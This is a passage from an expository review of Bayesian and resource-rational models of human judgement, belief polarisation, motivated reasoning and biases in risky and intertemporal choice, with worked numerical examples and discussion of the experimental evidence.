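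Starting points can also explain an unpacking effect that noise cannot. People may judge "lawyer" more probable if the question mentions common kinds of lawyer, and less probable if it mentions rare kinds, than if it just says "lawyer". A chain that starts among rare cases may stop before it reaches the common ones. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extended this account to choices, confidence and response times. In this model, the number of samples determines how long a response takes (*Noise in Cognition*), so researchers can check sample sizes against response times as well as answers.

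### How much thinking is worth its cost

In 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues showed that deciding after very few samples, even one, can be rational. Suppose someone has to choose between two options, and their posterior gives the better one a 70% chance of being right. If they draw one option from the posterior and choose it, they will be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of the time. Following the majority of three samples raises this to 61%, and following the majority of five raises it to 63%. With unlimited samples, they would reach 70%.

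Now suppose a right choice earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and each sample takes a second. If acting on a choice also takes a second, one sample per choice earns 288 points an hour and three samples earn only 204, because the person makes half as many choices. If acting takes 20 seconds, one sample earns about 27 points an hour and three earn about 36. The best number of samples therefore depends on how long it takes to act.

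Deciding from one sample could explain why people who learn that an option is right 70% of the time often choose it on about 70% of trials, even though they should choose it every time. They choose it more often when the reward is larger, as one would expect if larger rewards led them to draw more samples.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, made this reasoning into a general method. Anderson's rational analysis assumed as little as possible about mental limits, whereas resource-rational analysis includes them in the problem. Among all the strategies that a mind with given abilities could carry out, it looks for the one that maximises

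E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and computation used]

Lieder and Griffiths took the underlying idea from artificial intelligence, where a program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. Unlike exact Bayesian inference, this standard is always attainable, because it compares a program only with others that the machine can run.

Finding the best strategy could easily take more computation than solving the original problem. In resource-rational analysis, the researcher finds that strategy. People need not do so if evolution or practice has already given them good strategies, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

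### A price on changing one's mind

Researchers can apply the same method without deciding which strategy people use. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Griffiths do this in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), a journal paper that develops a 2023 conference paper of the same title by Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues. The 2025 paper assumes that a person balances getting close to the Bayesian answer against keeping the change from the prior small.

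Let q₀ be the prior probability of a hypothesis, p the Bayesian posterior and q the belief that the person settles on. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two possibilities, the divergence of q from p is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The person chooses q to minimise D(q, p) + λD(q, q₀), where λ is the price of changing a belief. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

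ln odds(q) − ln odds(p) + λ[ln odds(q) − ln odds(q₀)] = 0

By Bayes' rule, ln odds(p) is ln odds(q₀) plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Substituting this gives

ln odds(q) = ln odds(q₀) + ln(likelihood ratio) / (1 + λ)

This is Grether's equation with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on the evidence and 1 on the prior. If thinking takes no effort, λ is zero and the person follows Bayes' rule. Any positive λ produces underinference. If λ is 1 and dark clouds are three times as likely on wet days as on dry days, seeing them raises the person's probability of rain from 20% to 30%, whereas Bayes' rule would raise it to 43%.

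Zhu and colleagues compared this rule with the data Benjamin had collected on people who saw evidence in stages. Each answer could serve as the prior for the next, so the researchers did not have to guess what people believed beforehand. Across eight papers, the average weight was 0.47 on the evidence and 0.90 on the prior. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same regression on 127 observations from four papers, the weights were 0.33 and 0.95. In the model, the evidence weights imply a λ of about 1.1 and 2.0, respectively. The prior weights were close to the predicted 1, but the 95% confidence interval in the first analysis was 0.88 to 0.91, so people slightly discounted their earlier beliefs.

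The model can also explain why people give strong evidence less weight than weak evidence. If a person can make only a certain amount of change, that amount may cover most of what a weak signal justifies but only part of what a strong one does. Zhu and colleagues found that evidence received less weight as it became more informative, both in the data and in the model with a fixed limit on the total.

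But the weight on the evidence cannot exceed 1, so the model cannot explain why people treated the weakest signals in the card experiments as more than twice as strong as they were. It also fits badly with base-rate neglect, because a person who finds it hard to move away from the prior should not answer the cab problem as if there were no prior. The model might still apply if people who read a base rate never adopt it as their own belief, but it does not explain why they wouldn't.

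### Costs chosen to fit the answer

Critics of Bayesian models complained that modellers could choose a prior to suit the data, and resource-rational modellers can choose a cost as well. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* models someone estimating a coin's bias from a series of tosses. The person overestimates small probabilities on average if precise beliefs are costly, but underestimates them if the cost instead depends on how unpredictable they think the coin is, so a modeller who could choose the cost after seeing the data could explain either error.

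One answer is that each penalty predicts more than the error it was chosen to explain. In the coin example, a penalty on precision makes people forget old tosses, so their estimates keep fluctuating, while a penalty on unpredictability produces a fixed bias. A penalty chosen to explain the average error could therefore still fail to explain how estimates change over time.

A better safeguard is to measure the cost separately or let the experimenter control it, as Lieder and colleagues did in the anchoring experiments. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave people puzzles with different time limits. As the limits tightened, people gradually fell back on choices they had learned earlier, as expected if having less time keeps them closer to their priors.

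The evidence from children lacks this safeguard. Zhu and colleagues' model reproduced the rise in Bayesian answers between preschool and adulthood when they lowered its assumed penalty for thinking in equal steps from one age group to the next. Nobody had measured that penalty at each age, and almost any model in which children improve would produce a rising curve.

Lieder and Griffiths hope that what psychologists already know about memory and attention will restrict which cognitive limits a modeller can assume. They do not expect people's strategies to be perfectly resource-rational, so they would treat a failed prediction as a reason to revise the assumed goals or limits. A single failure therefore counts against one model, not the method. Griffiths and colleagues had distinguished a Bayesian model from the Bayesian framework in the same way. The distinction makes the general claim that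 people use their resources well as hard to refute as the Bayesian framework.

### Errors in the wrong direction

A shortage of time or memory can easily explain why a belief moves too little, but it is much harder to see why it would move a judgement the wrong way. This seems to happen in the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. In Zhu and Griffiths's model, the final belief always lies between the prior and the Bayesian answer. A person who expected the smaller object to be lighter, and then felt equal weights, could conclude that it was slightly lighter or that the two were equal, but not that it was heavier, however large the penalty on computation. Commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's article called such effects "anti-Bayesian" and asked whether limited resources could account for them.

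Limited precision can explain some perceptual errors that seem to contradict Bayesian inference. A line tilted slightly away from vertical looks more tilted than it is, although vertical lines are common and a prior should pull the judgement towards vertical. In 2015, Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explained this by supposing that the brain has a limited capacity for precision and uses more of it on common angles. Because the eye is less precise for larger tilts, a line with a considerably larger tilt could easily produce a reading of a slight tilt, but a line nearer to vertical could do so less easily. This asymmetry pushes the best estimate away from vertical, and the push can be stronger than the pull of the prior.

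The size-weight illusion seems to need a different explanation. Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams proposed in 2016 that people also judge what the objects are made of. If two objects weigh the same, the smaller must be denser, and in their model believing this raises the estimate of its weight. The model reproduced the illusion and made a new prediction that their experiment confirmed. It keeps Bayes' rule by changing what people are assumed to infer when they lift something, and it doesn't depend on the effort of thinking.

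## Wishes, convictions and polarised beliefs

A shortage of time or memory should distort a belief in much the same way whether or not the person wants it to be true. Under Bayes' rule, wishes should not affect beliefs either. Someone who wants a dry picnic has no reason to think rain less likely, because the wish does not change how often dark clouds come before rain. Yet people often seem to believe what suits them, and to leave an argument surer of the side they were already on. It is hard to test whether wishes are responsible, because Bayesians with different background beliefs can behave in much the same way as people who believe what suits them.

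### Supporters and opponents of the death penalty

The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. From 151 Stanford students, they chose 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, and rated on a scale from −8 to 8 how their views had changed. When students had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving towards it. They then read about the study's methods, criticisms and the researchers' replies. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

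Each group also thought the study supporting its own side was better done. Lord and colleagues accepted this, since anyone should be suspicious of a study that reports a herbal cure for cancer. But they objected when students used evidence they had already judged in the light of a belief to strengthen that same belief.

One weakness of the experiment is that students rated how much their own attitudes had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarisation in such ratings. But according to the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found polarisation. Some people do become more extreme after mixed evidence, but Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) describes this as infrequent.

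The experiment also had no control group, because everyone read both studies. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, instead gave randomly chosen groups different evidence about gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty. On average, people moved towards the evidence if they moved at all, whichever side they had started on, though averages cannot rule out that a few individuals moved away from it. In the death penalty experiment, each study shifted most people's belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, in the direction of its findings. Yet the 118 people who read one study on each side, as in 1979, reported moving apart even more than the original students had. People's reports of how they have changed are therefore poor evidence of polarisation.

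Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested arguments against the convictions people care most about, which may be the only ones they defend. They asked participants which issues mattered most to them and had a language model, GPT-3, write arguments against their positions. Calmly worded arguments either had no measurable effect or moderated people's views. Attitudes hardened only when the arguments were vitriolic. An insult gives little evidence about the issue, so the hardening looks more like anger than updating, although someone could infer that an opponent who resorts to insults has no better argument.

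### How two Bayesians can move apart

Suppose two people disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder, but agree on how likely any finding would be in each case. The likelihood ratio is then the same for both, so they must move in the same direction, however different their priors. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show that they can move in opposite directions if they also disagree about another relevant fact. For example, two spectators see an unfinished chess game in which white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

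The third fact can be the reliability of a source. Suppose an honest study is three times as likely to find deterrence if the death penalty deters murder as if it does not, and three times as likely to find none if it does not as if it does. Ann is 80% confident in deterrence and thinks that researchers who find none invent their data. Ben is 20% confident and thinks that researchers who find deterrence invent theirs. After reading one study of each kind, Ann goes to 92% and Ben to 8%, because each ignores the study they distrust. Benjamin describes an argument of this kind by Benoît and Dubra, which also explains why distrust and belief go together, since people who have always dismissed the studies on one side will tend to have ended up on the other.

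In Jern and colleagues' own example, neither Alice nor Bob distrusts one side's studies in particular. They agree that if most experts are right about the death penalty, a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth. If most experts are wrong, the experts' bias influences the research, and a study is equally likely to find either answer. The probability of a favourable study followed by an unfavourable one is 9% (0.9 × 0.1) if the experts are right and 25% (0.5 × 0.5) if they are wrong, so conflicting studies are evidence that the experts are wrong.

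Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and 80% confident that most experts think it does not. For her, the probability of the two conflicting studies is

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218 if it deters murder

0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122 if it does not

The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which raises Alice from 80% to 88%. Bob's views are the reverse of Alice's, so he falls from 20% to 12%. If they had read only the favourable study, both would have become more confident in deterrence, Alice rising to 93% and Bob to 33%. The students in 1979 also moved in the same direction as each other when they had seen only one result.

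Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out that the students reasoned like this. A critic could reply that you can justify almost any pair of beliefs by assuming some third fact. Jern and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they supplied the background facts. They told 417 people that a patient had one of four invented diseases, in two classes, and showed them how common each disease was. People said which class was more likely, then saw two test results that contradicted each other.

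In one condition, the test favouring the likelier class indicated a common disease and the other test indicated a rare one. The test indicating the rare disease was probably wrong, so people should have become surer of their first answer. In another condition, the test against their answer indicated the more common disease, so they should have become less sure. In a control condition, the tests indicated only the classes, so people should not have become more or less sure. Among people also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% became surer in the first condition, compared with 22% in the control. In the second condition, 63% became less sure, compared with 39% in the control. So background facts influenced whether people became surer, but in the first condition most people did not update as Bayes' rule required.

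### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias, as used here, means giving more weight to evidence that agrees with one's current belief than to equally strong evidence against it. In Grether's equation, the weight on the evidence, c, is higher when the evidence agrees with the belief. This is different from giving the prior too much weight, and people can show confirmation bias while also neglecting base rates.

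In Edwards's example, someone who is 75% confident that chips come from the mostly red urn, and who draws one red chip and one blue, should stay 75% confident because the two chips cancel out. If they give the red chip its full weight but the blue chip only half, their odds rise from 3 to about 4.6, and their confidence rises to 82%. Someone who began 75% confident in the mostly blue urn and discounted the red chip in the same way would move just as far in the other direction, so the two would polarise even though they agree on every fact about the urns.

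Experiments with chips and urns therefore test for this bias more cleanly than experiments about the death penalty. In 1967, Pitz, Downing and Reinhold found that people underinferred more from evidence that disagreed with their current belief than from evidence that agreed with it. After a single chip that disagreed with their belief, many people did not change their answer, or even became more confident. Two later experiments found the same bias, and two others found the opposite. Of three more recent experiments by economists, one found the bias and two did not. Benjamin considers the evidence for this bias stronger than the evidence that people favour good news, but notes that experiments with unambiguous chips may understate the bias in ordinary life.

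People have no reason to hope for a particular urn, other than wanting to have been right. A simpler explanation is that they only ask whether the evidence is compatible with the hypothesis they favour. One blue chip is not surprising from an urn that is 80% red, so they don't change their minds, forgetting that it would be much less surprising from the other urn. Another explanation is that people dislike going back on an answer. In a 1969 experiment, the bias almost vanished when people could not see their previous answer, but another experiment that year found that giving answers along the way hardly affected their final answers.

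In Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's 1999 model of such a bias, a person sometimes misreads evidence against their current belief as evidence for it, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. Suppose 60% of signals point to the truth, and somebody who believes the opposite misreads a third of those signals. They then see 60% of all signals as supporting their false belief, the 40% that do and the 20% they misread. More evidence tends to make them more confident in the false belief, and they may end up certain of it.

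### Good news and bad news

Wishes affect beliefs more directly if people respond more to good news than to bad. In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan asked people how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as having a car stolen or developing Parkinson's disease. They then told people how common each misfortune really was and asked again. People changed their estimates more when their first estimate was above the actual rate than when it was below it. Almost all later experiments with this design found the same.

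Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that flaws in the method produce this asymmetry. The definition of good news could be one cause. Suppose a healthy woman thinks that the average person has a 30% risk of some disease and that her own risk is 10%. She then learns that the average risk is only 20%. If her odds stay the same fraction of the average person's, her own risk falls to about 6%. But the experimenters count the 20% figure as bad news because it is higher than her 10% estimate for herself, so she seems to have responded to bad news by becoming more optimistic. Sharot and Neil Garrett replied in 2017 that the asymmetry remains when researchers correct for the flaws.

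People who receive good news in these experiments may also differ from those who receive bad news, since the kind of news depends on their first estimate. Some later researchers avoided this problem by inventing the figures and randomly setting them better or worse than the person's estimate, and they still found a larger response to good news.

Experiments by economists more often give people signals of known strength. Markus Möbius and colleagues had people take an IQ test, then gave them four signals about whether they had scored in the top half, each with a 75% chance of being right. People gave the evidence a weight of 0.27 when the news was good and 0.17 when it was bad. With these weights, someone at 50% moves to 57% after one good signal or 45% after one bad one, whereas Bayes' rule gives 75% and 25%. People therefore updated far too little on both, and the difference between good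 and bad news was small by comparison. That difference disappeared when people judged a robot's score, but only if the researchers left out people who had ever updated in the wrong direction or had never updated in the right one.

Möbius and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people enjoy thinking well of themselves but make worse decisions if they become overconfident. Such people should discount bad news, and also discount good news somewhat to limit the harm to their decisions.

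Other economists have not reliably found this pattern. Benjamin counts three papers in which people responded more to good news, three in which they responded more to bad news (at least when it concerned losses), and five with no difference. One of the three papers that found a stronger response to good news found it when people judged their own beauty but not their own intelligence. Differences in people's priors or in the kind of signal don't seem to explain the disagreement. Since economists' findings are mixed and psychologists' nearly all agree, the safest conclusion is that the asymmetry depends on features of the task that nobody has identified.

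### A psychological immune system

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2019 that such findings require a different theory of belief, in which a "psychological immune system" protects people's image of themselves as good, smart and competent. Because being wrong is painful, the theory says, people leave beliefs that matter little uncorrected, and when someone challenges a belief that is central to who they are, they hold it more strongly. Both responses would serve the system's purpose of protecting the self, rather than being mistakes by a system that aims at the truth.

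Mandelbaum's evidence includes a 1983 study in which people formed a view about firefighters and risk-taking from made-up evidence, and kept it after seeing much evidence against it. His most striking case is a 1975 study by Daniel Batson. Christian believers read an article claiming that the New Testament was a fabrication, and those who accepted it became more confident that Jesus was the son of God.

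Jern and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation of this as well. Someone who expects true believers to face attacks on their faith could count such an attack as evidence for the faith. This might explain why hearing about the article strengthened people's belief, but not how they could also accept that the article was true.

Haydar (2025) first replies, in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, that the theory predicts too much stubbornness. People change their minds about trivial things all the time, and political opinions often shift after organised deliberation or contact with opposing views. Batson's result is based on twelve believers from one youth programme who accepted the article, and nobody has properly replicated it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested 52 similar cases on more than 10,100 people and found no instance of the effect.

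Haydar also argues that a mind with limited computing power could produce such behaviour without any immune system. Such a mind can consult only some of the available evidence, and Haydar assumes it favours evidence that has been useful before. The facts that first led someone to a belief would then come to mind more readily than a new fact against it, even one the person has just accepted.

The first reply is a convincing answer to the claim that all belief change works this way. The second is weaker, because Haydar concedes that researchers know little about how the mind selects evidence. The second reply also stretches the idea of approximating Bayes' rule, since recalling more does not bring a person closer to the benchmark if the memories consistently leave out the evidence on one side. The account predicts that stubbornness will fade as new evidence becomes familiar, which an experiment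 could test.

### Limited thinking and useful beliefs

Recent models account for both people's limited computation and the advantages of holding a belief. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), suppose that people consider only a few hypotheses at a time, reweight them as evidence arrives, and sometimes think of new ones. In the motivated version of the model, people are disproportionately likely to think of new hypotheses they would prefer to be true.

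They repeated the disease experiment with 314 people. In the condition where people should have become surer, the benchmark rises from 65% to 83%. More people became surer there than in the control condition, but the average change in confidence was about the same in both. Where people should have become less sure, average confidence did fall. People therefore polarised less than ideal Bayesians would have, and a model in which people consider only two hypotheses at a time fitted their answers best. Someone with so few hypotheses in mind may never consider the one the evidence should have made them favour.

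To give people a reason to prefer one answer, Gelpí and colleagues gave another 1,206 people similar problems about their home state, such as a lake turning acidic, and told half of them that one of the two kinds of cause would raise their taxes by 5%. These people agreed that the outcome would affect them more, but the tax did not detectably change how they responded to the test results, and models without wishful thinking fitted better. Politics did influence people's initial beliefs, with liberals and moderates more inclined to blame human activity for acidity, whatever the initial information favoured. An imaginary tax is a weak motive compared with a religion or a reputation, so stronger motives could still have an effect.

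A later preprint, *Patterns of belief perseverance and polarization reflect a resource-rational balance*, fitted a family of such models to data from four earlier studies in which people had polarised. Groups often polarised less than the benchmark, although many individuals overreacted to the evidence.

### Telling a wish from an unusual prior

Someone who finds fault with every opposing study, or who becomes more convinced after reading mixed evidence, may be protecting a cherished belief or may simply distrust the source. Researchers cannot tell which from the person's answers alone. They can separate the two by changing what people want while keeping the evidence and people's background beliefs the same, as the tax was meant to do. A Bayesian's belief would not depend on the tax, whatever their prior.

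Paying people for accuracy is a similar test, because a Bayesian's beliefs would not change with the payment. Haydar cites experiments in which committed partisans gave more moderate answers to factual questions about politics when they could earn small sums for being right. Their beliefs may not have changed, however, because without the money they may have given answers that favoured their side instead of saying what they thought.

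Researchers can also test whether people can predict which way their beliefs will change. A standard Bayesian must expect her future belief to equal, on average, her present one. Alice becomes surer when the two studies conflict, but two studies that both found no deterrence would have lowered her confidence from 80% to 54%. If people could count on becoming surer whatever they read, no prior would explain it, but wishes or confirmation bias could.

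In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that even predictable polarisation can be rational when evidence is ambiguous. Finding a flaw in a study gives someone clear evidence against it, but if they look and find none, they cannot tell whether the study is sound or they missed something. People who look harder for flaws in studies they disagree with can expect to find more of them there. Dorst's argument requires dropping the standard Bayesian assumption that people always know what their evidence supports.

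Wishes can also influence which evidence people see. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a cheap and accurate test. If they cared only about what happens to them, they would not expect free information to leave them worse off, so the refusal suggests that they also care about what they believe. They may update perfectly on everything they learn, and an experiment that measured only their response to new evidence would miss the effect of the wish.

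## Preferences and choice: bias in what people want or error in how they see it

Even people with accurate beliefs do not always choose the option with the highest expected utility. Someone who turns down a good bet may dislike risk or may have misjudged the bet, and the refusal looks the same either way.

### Choosing the better option most of the time

When experimenters offer people the same gamble several times, many accept it on some occasions and refuse it on others. A theory in which people always take the best option can't account for this, so modellers usually let choice be partly random. The most common way is the softmax choice rule. For two options, A and B, it gives

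P(A) = exp(b × U(A)) / (exp(b × U(A)) + exp(b × U(B)))

where U is expected utility and b measures how consistently the person chooses. If b is zero, each option has a probability of one half. As b grows, the person takes the better option almost every time.

Before the clouds appeared, the person deciding about a picnic had an expected utility of 4 from going and 0 from staying at home. With a b of 0.5, this person goes with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Once the clouds have lowered the expected utility of going to −2.9, the person still goes 19% of the time. If it had fallen to −10, the person would go less than 1% of the time, because the rule makes mistakes rare when they lose a lot of expected utility.

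The rule follows from assuming that people work out each option's utility correctly, then add a certain kind of random error to it before comparing the options. It describes inconsistency well enough, but errors added at that stage do not explain why people tend to favour cautious options over risky ones, or early rewards over late ones.

### Gains, losses and small probabilities

Expected utility theory usually assumes that people care about the wealth they end up with. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people instead value gains and losses relative to a reference point, which is often what they have now. In their theory, people then multiply these values by decision weights, which differ from the probabilities.

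One departure the theory describes is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. An even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 is worth $2.50 on average. But for someone who gives losses 2.25 times as much weight as gains, a typical estimate, the bet has a value of 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 10, or −3.75, so they refuse it.

People also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With a commonly used weighting curve, a 10% chance counts as about 19% and a 90% chance as about 71%. Ignoring any curvature in the value of money, a 10% chance of $25 seems worth about $4.70 instead of $2.50, and a 90% chance about $17.80 instead of $22.50. For losses, attitudes to risk reverse. People pay more than $2.50 to escape a 10% chance of losing $25, but would rather face a 90% chance of losing it than pay $22.50. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) called these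 tendencies the fourfold pattern. The overweighting of small probabilities may help explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

The way a choice is described can also change what people choose, an effect psychologists call framing. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Most (84%) took the certain 500. Others imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% of them gambled. Both problems offer a choice between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000, so someone who cared only about the final amount would choose the same way in both.

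### A day's wait, now or next month

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. In the standard theory of patience, each day of waiting multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor, δ. Taking the $100 today implies that 100 is greater than 110δ. Choosing the $110 in the later pair implies that 110δ³¹ is greater than 100δ³⁰, which simplifies to 110δ being greater than 100, so no value of δ fits both choices.

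Hyperbolic discounting fits these choices. It divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + αt, so the value falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If α is 0.2 and value is proportional to money, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or about 92, and the person takes $100 today instead. When the same rewards are 30 and 31 days away, the $100 is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or about 15.3, so the person prefers the $110. On the thirtieth day, they will want to switch to the $100, whether or not they foresaw this and tried to prevent it.

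Prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting describe what people choose, but they don't show whether people who see their options clearly want to give losses extra weight or to prefer today to tomorrow so strongly.

### Caution without a dislike of risk

Economists traditionally explain caution by supposing that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. This explanation works badly for small bets. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. Loss aversion avoids this problem but doesn't explain why the mind would work in a way that costs people money.

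Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, suggest that people's caution about small risks has the same source as some errors in perception, and doesn't come from disliking those risks. When people estimate a number of dots without counting them, their errors grow in proportion to the number, and they overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. Khaw and colleagues think that people's intuitive sense of amounts of money is similarly imprecise. People know that $22 is more than $20, but when they weigh a gamble against a guaranteed sum without doing the arithmetic, they rely on a rough impression of each amount.

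Suppose a payoff X produces a mental signal r, which equals log X plus an error with variance ν². The person also has a prior, in which the logarithms of payoffs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². As when people combine sight and touch, the best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so the signal gets a weight of

β = (1/ν²) / (1/ν² + 1/σ²) = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

and the estimate of log X is βr + (1 − β)μ.

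Now let the person choose between a certain amount C and a probability p of winning X, with the same prior for both amounts. The estimated payoffs are proportional to exp(βr_X) and exp(βr_C), so the gamble seems better if

p × exp(βr_X) > exp(βr_C)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r_X − r_C > (1/β) × log(1/p)

The left side is log(X/C) on average, so the person takes the gamble half the time when

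X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

If the signals were exact, β would be 1, and the person would be indifferent when X was twice C, which is a fair bet at even odds. With a β of 0.8, X must be 2^1.25, or about 2.38, times C, so the person needs an even chance of about $23.80 to give up a certain $10. The person wants only to make as much money as possible on average, but the prior pulls both amounts towards the same middle value, so a payoff twice as large as another seems only about 1.74 times as large. The required ratio is the same for $1 as for $10, so caution doesn't fade as bets get smaller, whereas expected utility theory implies that it should.

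### Testing the noise

If only the ratio of the payoffs matters, multiplying both by the same number should leave choices unchanged. Khaw and colleagues tested this with 20 Columbia students, who each made several hundred choices between a guaranteed amount and a 58% chance of a larger one. The guaranteed amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the larger payoff was between one and four times as much. The experimenters avoided round numbers to discourage exact calculation, and repeated each choice in random order to see how often students' answers varied.

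Khaw and colleagues plotted the frequency of gambling against the ratio of the payoffs, and the curves for the six certain amounts were nearly the same, although the one for $31.40 was somewhat flatter. For 19 of the 20 students, the data favoured a single curve over separate ones. The noisy-coding model fitted much better than a softmax rule with a curved utility for money, although each had two adjustable parameters. In the noisy-coding model, caution and inconsistency both come from imprecise signals, while the softmax rule has a separate parameter for each.

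If the theory is right, people whose choices are more erratic should also be more cautious. Khaw and colleagues found this, and Garcia and colleagues replicated it. Other researchers found that people became more cautious when they had to keep something else in mind. These results are better evidence for the theory than the fit of the curves, because we would have no reason to expect either if people just had a fixed taste for safety.

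The same reasoning predicts the opposite for losses. People underestimate how much larger a possible loss is than a certain one, so they gamble to avoid the certain loss. This could explain why people gambled in one of Kahneman and Tversky's two framing problems but not in the other. However, the simplest version of the model does not produce loss aversion. If gains and losses have the same prior and equally noisy signals, a person would, more often than not, accept an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10.

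The experiment also did not test how people treat probabilities, since the chance of winning was always 58%. Martins (2006), in *Probability biases as Bayesian inference*, offers a similar account of probability weighting. In daily life, a stated probability often comes from a limited number of cases, so a Bayesian would not take it at face value. If "10%" means one success in ten cases, adding one success and one failure, as in the Bayesian sampler, gives an estimate of (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 17%. In the same way, 90% becomes 83%. Like people's weights, these estimates are too high for low probabilities and too low for high ones, but they match the stated probability at 50%, whereas people's weights do so at about a third. To move that point, Martins has to assume that people initially expect the worse outcome, and the resulting curve departs less from the stated probabilities than the data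 do. Martins designed the account to agree with known biases, so its rough agreement with them is not an independent test.

Loss aversion may also depend on what people have recently seen. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart reported in 2015 that they could make it disappear or reverse by changing the range of gains and losses in the bets. Critics replied that the estimate for each condition came from a different set of bets, and that the difference between conditions vanished when they used only the bets common to all of them. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* concedes this, but maintains that the range affects which bets people accept and that the usual estimate is an unreliable measure of loss aversion.

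### Impatience from poor foresight

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) applies the same idea to time. It models someone who is perfectly patient, and so values a pleasure next year as much as the same pleasure today, but who has to imagine what future events will be like. The imagined value is right on average but noisy, and the noise is greater for events further in the future.

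Let the true value of an event be u. The person's prior for such values has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and imagining an event t days away adds an error with variance s²t. The weight on the imagined value is then

σ² / (σ² + s²t) = 1 / (1 + αt), where α = s²/σ²

On average, the person therefore estimates the event's value as u/(1 + αt), which is the formula for hyperbolic discounting. A reward available now keeps its full value because judging it takes no foresight. The person has only a vague impression of a distant reward, so they sensibly move their estimate towards a typical value, which makes the reward seem worth less.

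On this account, α measures how quickly foresight deteriorates relative to how much events usually vary in value. Somebody who learned to imagine next month more vividly and accurately would seem to become more patient, even if what they cared about stayed the same. If impatience is a taste, better foresight should not alter it. The account seems to suit a holiday or a course of treatment better than a choice between $100 and $110, since nobody has to imagine which amount is larger. But people may still find it hard to foresee what the money will buy and how much they will need it.

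### Lotteries with the risk removed

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) uses a more direct way to tell a dislike of risk from an error, which is to remove the risk and see whether the behaviour remains. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, for instance 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing, and stated how much the set was worth to them. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain, so any other valuation of the mirror is a mistake.

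In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued the lottery and mirror versions of 12 such tasks. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People overvalued 10% of $25 and undervalued 90% of it even when no chance was involved. Those who departed further from the average payoff for lotteries also tended to do so for mirrors (correlation 0.62), and only 14% showed the fourfold pattern for lotteries alone. Oprea concluded that much of what prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated objects and reveals little about what people want.

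Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied in 2025 that the experiment had confused people. Simonsohn explained on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of mirrors was correct, while the median valuation of lotteries followed prospect theory. About 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of a prize more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers could also resemble the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue an object worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50. The same people would do this for both lotteries and mirrors, so their valuations of the two would be correlated.

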